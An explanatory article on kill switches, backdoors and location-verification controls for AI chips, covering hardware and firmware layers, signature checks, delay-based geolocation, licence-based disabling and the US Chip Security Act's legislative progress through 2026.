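# Kill switches, backdoors and government-mandated controls in AI chips

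## What a kill switch and a backdoor are in an AI chip

A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner stop a device from working, usually remotely. A backdoor is a way into a device or its data that bypasses its normal protections and that the owner either does not know about or cannot control. Since 2025, governments and companies have argued over whether AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems, contain either, and whether the law should require something similar. Members of the US Congress want exported chips to carry controls that would expose smuggling. In November 2026, their proposal, the Chip Security Act, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chinese regulators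 suspect that such controls may already exist. They summoned the US chip company Nvidia over concerns that someone could track and remotely turn off its H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits, as Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from the same year, says the company's chips "do not and should not" have kill switches or backdoors.

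These parties often use the same words for functions that differ a good deal and that sit in different parts of the machine.

### The layers of control

The chips in dispute are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network largely involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which is the same kind of work, so the same design works for both. A data-centre GPU sits on a circuit board in a server, usually beside several others, and receives its jobs from an ordinary processor called the host. Commands can reach the GPU from at least five layers of hardware and software.

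| Layer | What it is | Who normally holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and fuses | The circuits, plus tiny links that an electric current can alter once to store a setting for good | The chip's designer, mostly before sale |
| Firmware | Low-level software that runs on the chip or its board and starts and manages it | The chip maker writes and approves it; the operator usually decides when to install it |
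| Driver | A program on the host that turns other software's requests into commands for the chip | The chip maker writes it; the server's administrator picks the version |
| Management controller | A small separate computer on the server board through which operators can monitor, restart or update the machine remotely | The data-centre operator, using firmware from the server's maker |
| Cloud software | Programs that share machines out among paying customers | The cloud company; customers control only their own jobs |

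Makers use fuses to give each chip an identity, to shut off faulty circuits and to close test connections before sale. An owner cannot reverse these changes, which is why some researchers would put controls in the hardware too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip. The same researchers had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware as the quickest route, but a skilled attacker with the chip in hand might defeat it by breaking it at a single point. However, makers typically cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, so a faulty security feature could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Makers can fix some firmware flaws with an update.

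Firmware controls the chip's speed and voltage and whether it starts, and it can change after the sale. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), firmware updates could let chips report their location, or make them depend on periodic authorisation from the compute provider, without physical redesign. A buyer who inspects a chip on delivery therefore learns only how it behaves with the firmware installed at the time, and a later update may change that behaviour.

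In the upper layers, the ability to stop a chip is routine. A technician can cut a server's power through its management controller without defeating any protection in the GPU. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI computing capacity, can suspend a customer's account and end all of the customer's running jobs. This may be as bad for the customer as a dead chip, but it is not a kill switch in the sense used here, because the neocloud owns the machine or runs it for the owner.

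The US proposal does not require the control to be at a particular layer. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 defines a "chip security mechanism" as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or as a physical measure, and it counts periodic on-site audits among the options (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Either on-site inspections or a new circuit could therefore satisfy the definition.

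### Signatures and signing keys

Nearly all chips use digital signatures to tell genuine firmware from forgeries. A digital signature is a number attached to a file. It shows that the holder of a particular secret approved the file and that nobody has altered it since.

The signer has two linked numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may have. Software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which changes if the file changes even slightly. The signer then combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can recover the fingerprint from the signature and check whether it matches the file's.

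In a toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, the public key might be the pair 33 and 3, and the signing key 7. To sign a fingerprint of 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the chip raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. With numbers this small, a forger could split 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the signing key from there. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and their safety depends on how hard it is to split numbers of that size.

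The maker stores its public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the chip's silicon or fuses. When the power comes on, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on. If a check fails, the chip does not run the code. This protects the owner, since an intruder who gets into the server cannot simply load doctored firmware. It also prevents the owner from running replacement firmware of their own or removing a function that the maker has put in.

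The signature check identifies the key used to sign an update, but not who used it or why. A chip will therefore accept a correctly signed update whether it comes from the maker acting freely, the maker under orders from the issuing state (the government that has legal power over the maker), or a thief with a copy of the key. The check also doesn't reveal what the code does, so signed firmware passes even if it has a hidden function. One partial remedy is to divide the authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions arrangements in which several parties would have to agree, cryptographically, before a chip could be used.

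A chip can also sign reports with its own private key, so that a distant party can be confident which chip is answering. This works only if the key stays inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if someone extracts the key, other chips can pose as the original and give a false location for it.

### Four powers

Locating a chip, observing its work, limiting its performance and disabling it are four separate powers, but public debate tends to treat tracking and shutting down as the same thing. According to Tang, for example, China's regulators cited unnamed US experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

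Locating a chip means learning where it is, either from signals it sends or by sending someone to look. This does not by itself change how the chip runs. Any harm comes from what whoever learns the location does with it.

Some forms of observing are much more intrusive than others. The mildest is telemetry, data about a device's state or use, such as its temperature or power draw, that it sends to its operator or maker. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software also collects internet addresses and time stamps, according to the finance site Parameter. Nvidia describes the software as "read-only telemetry" with no ability to disable chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses the most intrusive form, on-chip mechanisms for policing treaties that would open a chip's code and data to checking, with measures to preserve confidentiality. Owners willing to share temperature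 readings might well object to such checks.

Limiting a chip means making it slower or less useful while it keeps working. Someone might lower its speed, or restrict its connections to other chips so that it cannot join the large clusters on which developers train big models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could allow exports of such network-limited chips to countries that they would not trust with normal ones. A limit that someone can tighten from abroad gives them leverage over the buyer after the sale. Nvidia's H20, which it designed to stay within US rules, does not give anyone this leverage because its limits are fixed before sale.

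Strictly speaking, a "kill switch" is a way to disable a chip. It doesn't have to involve a command to stop. A chip can be designed to start only with a valid licence, or to need a new signed certificate periodically, in which case whoever issues the certificates can stop the chip by not renewing them.

US lawmakers have considered several of these powers. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips (location) and to prevent unlicensed ones from booting up (disabling). The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, was milder in draft. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches, forbids features that disable a chip "without due process", and postpones throttling and telemetry until after a feasibility study and a later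 review. A foreign buyer could fairly note that this wording leaves room for disabling a chip after due process, and that Congress could still return to the measures it postponed.

That suspicion also has a technical basis. The four powers are separate functions, but one mechanism can provide several of them. A geofence, for instance, combines two, because the chip works out where it is and then stops or slows outside a permitted area. And if the maker can sign new firmware for a chip that only reports its location, the maker can in principle sign firmware that does more, as far as the circuits allow. So a promise that a control only locates chips is partly a promise about how someone will use the signing key.

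### Three questions to ask of any feature

Three questions help to sort one feature from another. Is it disclosed? Can the owner refuse it? And who can trigger it?

A maker can disclose that a feature exists without disclosing what it collects. A customer's ability to refuse a feature can also change over time. Parameter described Nvidia's monitoring service as voluntary, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, at neoclouds outside the United States. The software may not have changed, but those companies can no longer refuse it on the same terms. Anyone who can compel the person with the key, or steal the key, can also trigger a feature.

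The answers also distinguish vulnerabilities, backdoors and disclosed controls, which people often call by one name. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Nvidia gives the examples of Spectre and Meltdown, which security researchers found in ordinary processors. A backdoor is deliberate, and the owner either does not know about it or has no control over it. A disclosed control is a documented function with a known purpose and, ideally, a named party who may use it.

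The last two can overlap, and much of the dispute is about the overlap. If Congress required a control by public statute, the control would not be secret, but the chip's owner could not refuse it and someone else might be able to trigger it. Supporters can call such a control a security feature. Nvidia would probably call it a backdoor, since it used that word for the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose design openly included government access. The broader usage is reasonable if it is consistent, but it means that "there is no backdoor" and "there is no secret backdoor" are different assurances.

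A phone's "remote wipe" can erase everything on the device, but it isn't a kill switch as long as only the owner can trigger it. The maker advertises the feature, and the owner can leave it off or trigger it with an account password after losing the phone. If an employer manages the phone, the employer may hold the trigger instead, which would make it a kill switch. Some people offer remote wipe as a model for AI chips. Nvidia rejects the comparison, saying that an optional software feature under the user's control is nothing like a hardware backdoor. It likens a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The objection is sound, but who controls the switch and whether it is optional matter more than whether it is software or hardware. A compulsory software switch controlled by a stranger would be just as objectionable as a hardware backdoor, and a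 hardware switch that only the owner could use would be far less so.

A maker's firmware update is harder to classify. The maker usually announces it and lists the main changes, but few owners can check the list against the code. The operator can normally decline to install it, but then misses the security fixes in the same package. Usually the maker signs an update and the operator installs it, but where updates install automatically, the maker can act alone. None of this makes an update a backdoor, but updates are the ordinary way a new control could reach chips already in use.

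Engineers use debugging ports during development to halt a processor, read its memory and change its settings. Makers normally close or lock these ports before sale. If one stays open and undocumented, anyone who knows about it and can reach it can observe the chip's work or stop it, and the owner cannot refuse because they don't know the port exists. Reaching the port usually takes physical access to the board, but a network connection may be enough if the port also connects to the management controller. The open port is a backdoor if someone left it open on purpose and a vulnerability if an engineer forgot to close it. An outsider who finds it in a finished chip often cannot tell which it is.

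## How location checks work and what they reveal

US lawmakers are closer to requiring a way to locate chips than any of the other three powers. They want location verification, a check that a chip is in the country or region where it is supposed to be. Researchers favour timing the chip's reply to a message, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Many later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

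### Timing a reply

A delay-based check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, meaning a computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and uses the chip's public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The server multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the message went out and back.

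The random number changes the question each time, so no one can record the chip's answer once and play it back from a machine next to the server. The server can do all the timing, so the check need not rely on a clock that the chip's owner could tamper with.

The last step gives an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance from the server to the chip, t is the round-trip time, and v is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If a reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.012 / 2 = 1,200 km away. Each additional millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to this maximum distance.

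IAPS gives an example using one-way signal times, which need no halving. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. A circle of that radius does not reach China. It leaves North Korea as a theoretical possibility, but IAPS discounts this because the country's internet connections are so poor. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance is 4,848 km, a radius that covers all of Japan and most of China. The check then cannot rule out that the chip is in China, though it does not prove that it is there, and IAPS treats this result as a reason to investigate.

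Real replies are always slower than the formula's ideal because cables bend, equipment along the route queues messages, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. These delays add to t and so raise the cap, but the true distance stays below it. An owner who deliberately holds back replies gets the same effect. Delays can therefore raise the cap for a chip in Tokyo until Shanghai falls within it, but they cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near Osaka. Shanghai and Osaka are roughly 1,350 km apart, so even a straight, idle cable would need about 13.5 milliseconds for the round trip, compared with 9.33 for the chip in Tokyo.

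A cheat therefore has to make replies faster to fake a location close to the server. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, so someone who built one could beat a cap calculated for fibre. The checker could use the higher speed in the formula, which would make the cap physically unbeatable but widen the 12-millisecond circle to a radius of 1,800 km. Chips with honest owners would then often fail to prove that they were close enough, perhaps more than half the time, judging by IAPS's trials with real ping times.

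Dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic, is an easier option. Signals travel no faster in it than in other fibre, but they avoid the queues and detours of the public internet. This helps against a checker who has allowed for ordinary internet delays and drawn a smaller circle than the formula justifies, though it does not break the cap. Checkers are most tempted to draw the circle too small near a border. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a server in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip answered within a millisecond. IAPS estimates that a strand of dark fibre between the two cities would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

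The scheme also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can place another device beside the landmark, where it can impersonate the chip and respond quickly enough to pass the check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

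### A region, not an address

With one server, the chip can be located only to within a circle. Using several servers narrows this to the area where all the circles overlap. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to within about 10 km to about 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and on how many landmarks are nearby.

The main obstacle to doing better is that internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In one of the paper's examples, a message from Moscow to a website in New York passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. In another, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away.

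Software can still estimate a chip's location by searching for the position that best fits the distance estimates from all the landmarks, a technique described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). According to IAPS, recent algorithms have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nevertheless describes the approach as relatively imprecise.

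A best guess of a chip's location is easier to corrupt than a cap on its distance from a landmark, because added delay can shift the guess as well as make it less precise. Researchers whom IAPS cites shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km this way, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Another group showed that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km. But a government that only wants to know whether a chip is outside China can rely on caps instead, and it can keep its landmarks in friendly countries, where Chinese agents would find them harder to reach.

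The cost is modest, although estimates have risen. IAPS first thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range and adds up to $1 million for the firmware. A basic version has already run on Nvidia's H100 chips using Google's cloud servers, and Nvidia has since developed its own. Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsored the bill's tracking measures, says Nvidia representatives privately described them as feasible. The checks don't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, because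 a chip needs power and a network connection to reply.

### Satellites, internet addresses and inspectors

| Method | Accuracy | Ways to defeat it | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | About 10 to 1,000 km | An extracted key, dark fibre or a hijacked landmark | The chip's rough position each time it answers |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | Fake signals, from equipment costing about $200 | The exact building |
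| IP address | Often the country, sometimes the city | A relay in another country | Little, since every connection already carries one |
| On-site inspection | The rack that holds the chip | Dummy servers and false labels | Entry to the site, floor plans and inventories |

Satellite positioning is much more precise than a delay check, but the chip calculates its position from unencrypted civilian signals, which a cheap transmitter can imitate. Researchers at the University of Texas once steered an $80 million yacht off course by imitating these signals, and its instruments didn't register a problem. The signals also penetrate data centres poorly, and the chip would need an antenna. An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, is free to look up, but it shows only where traffic appears to come from, and anyone can route traffic through another country.

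An inspector who reads the serial numbers on chips can still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. US prosecutors alleged that the men had shipped real servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. The paper therefore recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. It also considers a cheaper alternative: officials pick chips at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request came.

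Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks and on-site inspections equally high for effectiveness, but they class inspections as invasive and delay checks as not invasive. Those labels describe how much access the checker needs, not what a government could learn by storing the results. Delay checks may be more intrusive in that second sense, because a server can query a chip every hour while an inspector visits only occasionally.

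### What the records add up to

A single location check shows that a particular chip was running at a certain moment, within a certain distance of a server. Thousands of checks, stored with each chip's identity, reveal much more. If a cloud company has 20,000 chips and each must answer once a day, storing the checks would produce 20,000 records a day.

Whoever holds the records can count the distinct keys to find how many chips the company has in operation, and can track the growth in that number. Chips whose delays to every landmark match closely are probably in the same building or campus, so the records also suggest how many sites the company has and how it divides its chips among them. The IP addresses in the replies may narrow down where those sites are. If 2,000 chips stop replying and resume ten days later with different delays, the company has probably moved them. If 3,000 stop together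 and resume after six hours with the same delays, a power or network failure is more likely.

IAPS presents some of these inferences as benefits. It suggests that regulators could tell that a chip had moved if its usual delay changed. They could also detect large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the AI model their owner might be training. IAPS says finding clusters would be impractical unless the positions were accurate to within several kilometres. Matching patterns of delay might partly avoid this limit, since they can show that chips are together without showing exactly where they are.

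A company would seldom mind disclosing which country its chips are in, since its customers usually know. It would care more about revealing the size and growth of its fleet, which a rival could use to judge its plans, and outages it had not announced. The chip maker already has sales records, but it would also learn from location checks which chips are running and where.

For a military, the most sensitive information a location check can reveal is where its chips are and when they go offline. A delay check is too coarse to provide a target by itself, but it could help an enemy confirm which of several known buildings holds the computers. If the chips suddenly stopped responding after an attack, the attacker would know that it had worked. A defence ministry therefore has good reason to refuse even a coarse check if another government can see the results.

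For a company that hosts a journalist's files or a news site, however, the country can be sensitive information because it determines whose police and courts have jurisdiction over the machine. The check identifies a chip but not the customer using it, so the danger arises when someone can match the records with the host's customer list. A small host with one location is more exposed than a large cloud company, where a customer's work may run on any of thousands of chips.

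In a location check, the chip replies with a signature on a random number, and this reply does not depend on the job the chip is doing. A check that works as described therefore does not disclose data, models or workloads, or even whether the chip is training a model or sitting idle.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that ping-based checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That is fair for the data a chip processes, but whether the checks expose patterns of ownership and movement depends on how often they run and who keeps the results. IAPS says that its method would not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring, because it lets owners make verifiable claims about their own chips. But if the law obliges owners to answer, they lose much of that choice, and refusing looks suspicious. A checker concerned only with smuggling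 could reduce the privacy risk by recording whether each chip passed and deleting the timings.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, have location verification before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

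The Secretary had the same 180 days to require whoever held the export licence or other authorisation to report diversion. The holder would have to promptly tell the Commerce Department's export-control chief about any credible information that a product was not at the licensed location, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Tampering included attempts to fool the location check. The Secretary could also keep a record of where each exported product was and who was using it.

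The bill also required the Secretary and the Secretary of Defense to study, within a year, mechanisms other than location checks, including "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Workload verification means checking what a chip is computing, which a location check does not reveal. Modifying a smuggled chip's functionality could well include slowing or disabling it. The study had to weigh the costs, including any new vulnerabilities, but if the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the bill obliged the Secretary to require it within two years. This text does not include the ban on disabling chips "without due process" that CSIS described in a draft.

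The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with industry to explore using location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it did not call for a legal mandate. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who sponsored the House version of the Chip Security Act, nevertheless says the bill directly supports the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

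The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. By then, as Rehman points out, the main requirement would take effect after a year instead of 180 days, and the study of further mechanisms would be due after two years instead of one. Enhanced mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff, and expected officials to refuse more export licences.

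Huizenga offered a revised text in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lets the Secretary choose among audits, written assurances from trusted companies, ping-based checks and other methods, and vary them by region and company. It covers only data-centre products outside the United States and does not direct the Secretary to demand hardware changes for location checks. The Secretary could still keep the record of locations and users, and could require anyone from the chip's designer to its distributor to supply information for it.

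The June text also says only that the Commerce Department's rules "may" include a duty to report, which the committee's text required. The 2025 bill made a licence holder report credible information that something was wrong, whereas under the June text a report could be due whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A broken network link could cause such a failure, although the rules must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

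The June text neither requires nor forbids remote disabling. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban, and the Secretary would keep the option of requiring "enhanced" mechanisms after the later study, as well as any existing powers under export-control law.

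There are reasons to doubt that a Secretary could use the bill to impose a kill switch. The mechanisms it lists all help show that a chip has not been diverted, which a kill switch does not do. The text also no longer includes the studies of workload verification and of modifying smuggled chips. A court might well decide that Congress had not granted the power. Still, the June text does not contain the words "may not require", which a foreign buyer looking for a firm guarantee would want.

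The defence bill is now the Chip Security Act's most likely route into law. In July 2026, Beijing denounced a move to add three export-control measures to the bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills, and cited a Bloomberg report that the text might appear within days.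 The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the three. As of 5 December 2026 it was not law, and the negotiators' final text could still differ from the June version, including on kill switches.

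## How a chip could be disabled from a distance

There are at least four ways to disable a chip from a distance, or to make it less useful.

| Design | Message sent | What the chip checks | What stops | How the owner could resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation command | A signed order to stop | The signature and the chip's own identity number | All computing, at once | Block the message or disconnect |
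| Expiring licence | A signed permit, renewed periodically | The signature, the identity number and whether the permit is still good | Some or all computing, when the permit runs out | Store up permits or attack the hardware |
| Location lock | Proof of position from a trusted source | Whether the position is an approved one | Start-up | Fake the position |
| Withheld support | None | Usually nothing | Updates and online services, while the chip itself keeps running | Keep the old software |

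### A command to stop

The issuer signs a message ordering a named chip, or batch of chips, to stop. Firmware on the chip checks the signature and the name, then halts the chip. If the chip is connected, this could happen within seconds. The firmware must also record the order in memory that survives a power cut, or the owner could undo the shutdown by restarting the machine.

The operator of a data-centre GPU can block a revocation command by dropping it at a firewall or unplugging a cable, because the GPU normally reaches the internet only through equipment the operator runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects the design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. Smugglers would be the first to disconnect their chips, so the command would work best against owners who had never tried to hide, such as a company that bought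 its chips legally before its government fell out with the state issuing the command.

### A licence that runs out

With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless a message arrives. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs the file. The chip then goes through these steps:

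1. On starting, it looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and works normally.
4. It counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

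Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under seven days, so a 90-day licence would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles.

Suppose that a company has 10,000 chips on 90-day licences that expire evenly over the period, and the issuer stops renewing them. After t days, for t up to 90, the number of disabled chips is:

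disabled chips = 10,000 × t / 90

The company loses about 111 chips a day, so a third have stopped working after 30 days and all of them by day 90. This happens without the issuer sending anything or needing a connection to the chips. A revocation command would have stopped all the connected chips on the first day, but it would not have affected the disconnected ones. If all the licences had the same expiry date, every chip would keep working until that date and then stop.

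The length of the licence determines how much time an owner has to negotiate, go to court or find other chips. Bill Foster, the congressman who proposed stopping unlicensed chips from booting, has suggested renewing licences every six months. If expiry dates were evenly spread, the company would then lose about 55 chips a day. One calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes two licences a day, which would make non-renewal almost as fast as a command.

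Owners could save up licences. If each of the 10,000 chips had one spare 90-day licence, the first would stop on about day 90 and the last on day 180. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes that each security block in the chip generate a fresh random number and accept only a licence made for that number, so an owner cannot collect licences in advance.

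Several governments could also share the power to issue licences. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk on his plans, imagines six countries each holding a key, with any four able to issue a licence. No government could then license chips or cut them off alone, but any three could cut them off by refusing to sign. Sharing the keys therefore protects owners less well under a licence scheme than under a revocation scheme with the same rule, where four governments would have to agree to cut chips off.

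### A chip that starts only in approved places

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that could determine their own location and restrict their own operation in areas under export controls. Such a chip would need a reliable source of location data. Foster describes one in his talk, although he proposes it only for proving location. A "sentinel", perhaps a locked-down iPhone that gets its position from satellites, would sit on the data centre's internal network and send a query to each GPU in turn. A signed reply within 10 microseconds would show that the GPU was no more than about a mile away.

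A location lock could reverse this exchange. When starting up, the chip would send the sentinel a random number and boot only if a signed reply came back fast enough and gave an approved position. But because the owner controls the building, they could try to feed the sentinel false satellite signals.

An issuer could get much the same result by renewing licences only for chips that had passed a location check. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing as a way to enforce limits on where a chip may be and who may use it. Licensing is probably safer for an honest owner than an automatic lock, because an official can ask about a failed check before refusing to renew. A chip acting alone cannot distinguish a smuggled server from one with a broken antenna. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats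 false alarms as an open research problem, because they could disrupt lawful users.

### Withheld software and services

A maker can also stop supplying drivers, firmware updates or online services, as suppliers of other equipment have done. The chip receives no message and keeps running with the software it has. The harm builds slowly as security flaws go unrepaired and new AI programs require newer drivers. An owner who changes nothing can keep using the chip for a good while. Customers who rent chips from a cloud company do not have this option.

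Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence product confirms the integrity of chips through a remote service that the company runs. If an operator has set its systems to hold back confidential work until that check succeeds, losing the service would stop the work, although the chips would still function. A supplier can also use commercial pressure. Cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so a provider that refuses can lose that status, though its chips would keep working.

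*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlines a security module that blocks a chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date. The module is meant to make users install security fixes. But the chip's maker could also use it to disable a chip, even without a licensing scheme, by declaring the current firmware obsolete and withholding the update from the owner.

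### When the network is down

Every design needs a rule for what the chip does when it receives no signal. The chip is said to fail open if it keeps working and to fail closed if it stops. Revocation commands fail open, so disconnecting the chip defeats them. Licences fail closed once they expire. A location lock could do either, depending on whether the chip starts when it cannot establish its position.

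Suppose a hospital runs software for reading scans on its own servers, and the chips have 90-day licences with evenly spaced expiry dates. A criminal attack then takes its network offline for three weeks. If the hospital renews each licence on the day it expires, it loses 21/90 of its chips, or about 23%. If it renews each one with 30 days left, it loses none. With one-day licences, it would lose all of them within a day, while its staff were already dealing with an emergency. The danger to patients would depend on whether the doctors could manage without the software.

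A power grid operator has a harder problem, because a blackout can cut electricity and communications together. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. The operator's chips would therefore restart after a blackout without permission to compute, perhaps while the links to the issuer were still down. Petrie's earlier design also loses the rest of a partly used licence when the power fails, but the chip can load a spare from its memory. Spare licences would equally help a smuggler keep chips running after the issuer tried to shut them down.

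*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that issue licences, the chips would be permanently disabled, so the paper also calls for several encrypted backups of the keys in different places.

A scheme could also restrict a chip without shutting it down completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which a chip without a licence might run at reduced capacity instead of stopping. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, on a proposed system of flexible controls for AI chips, includes the option of requiring a licence only for computations within a certain range of sizes. If the threshold were high enough, a hospital running a modest model would never need a licence, but a state that wanted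 leverage over the hospital could set the threshold lower.

### Air-gapped data centres

An air-gapped data centre has no connection to outside networks, so a revocation command cannot reach it. Militaries and intelligence agencies use air gaps to protect secrets, and a smuggler might use one to hide. Withholding cloud services has no effect on a site that never used them, and staff can carry in by hand any updates they can still obtain. Delay checks from distant servers also fail, although a sentinel inside the building might still work.

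Licensing does not need a live connection, so an air gap does not protect chips from it. Under Petrie's scheme, the owner collects the chips' identity numbers, sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and carries the signed licences back to the chips. If renewals stop, the chips stop working once their licences run out, as they would anywhere else.

The data that must leave the building varies by scheme. Petrie's basic scheme needs little more than a list of identity numbers, although a regulator worried about stockpiling would also want signed reports. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* needs about 10 kilobytes of fresh random numbers from each chip at each renewal, or roughly 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips. According to the paper, this may raise fears of leaks. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a security officer could not easily confirm that the files contained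 no secrets.

### Who has proposed what

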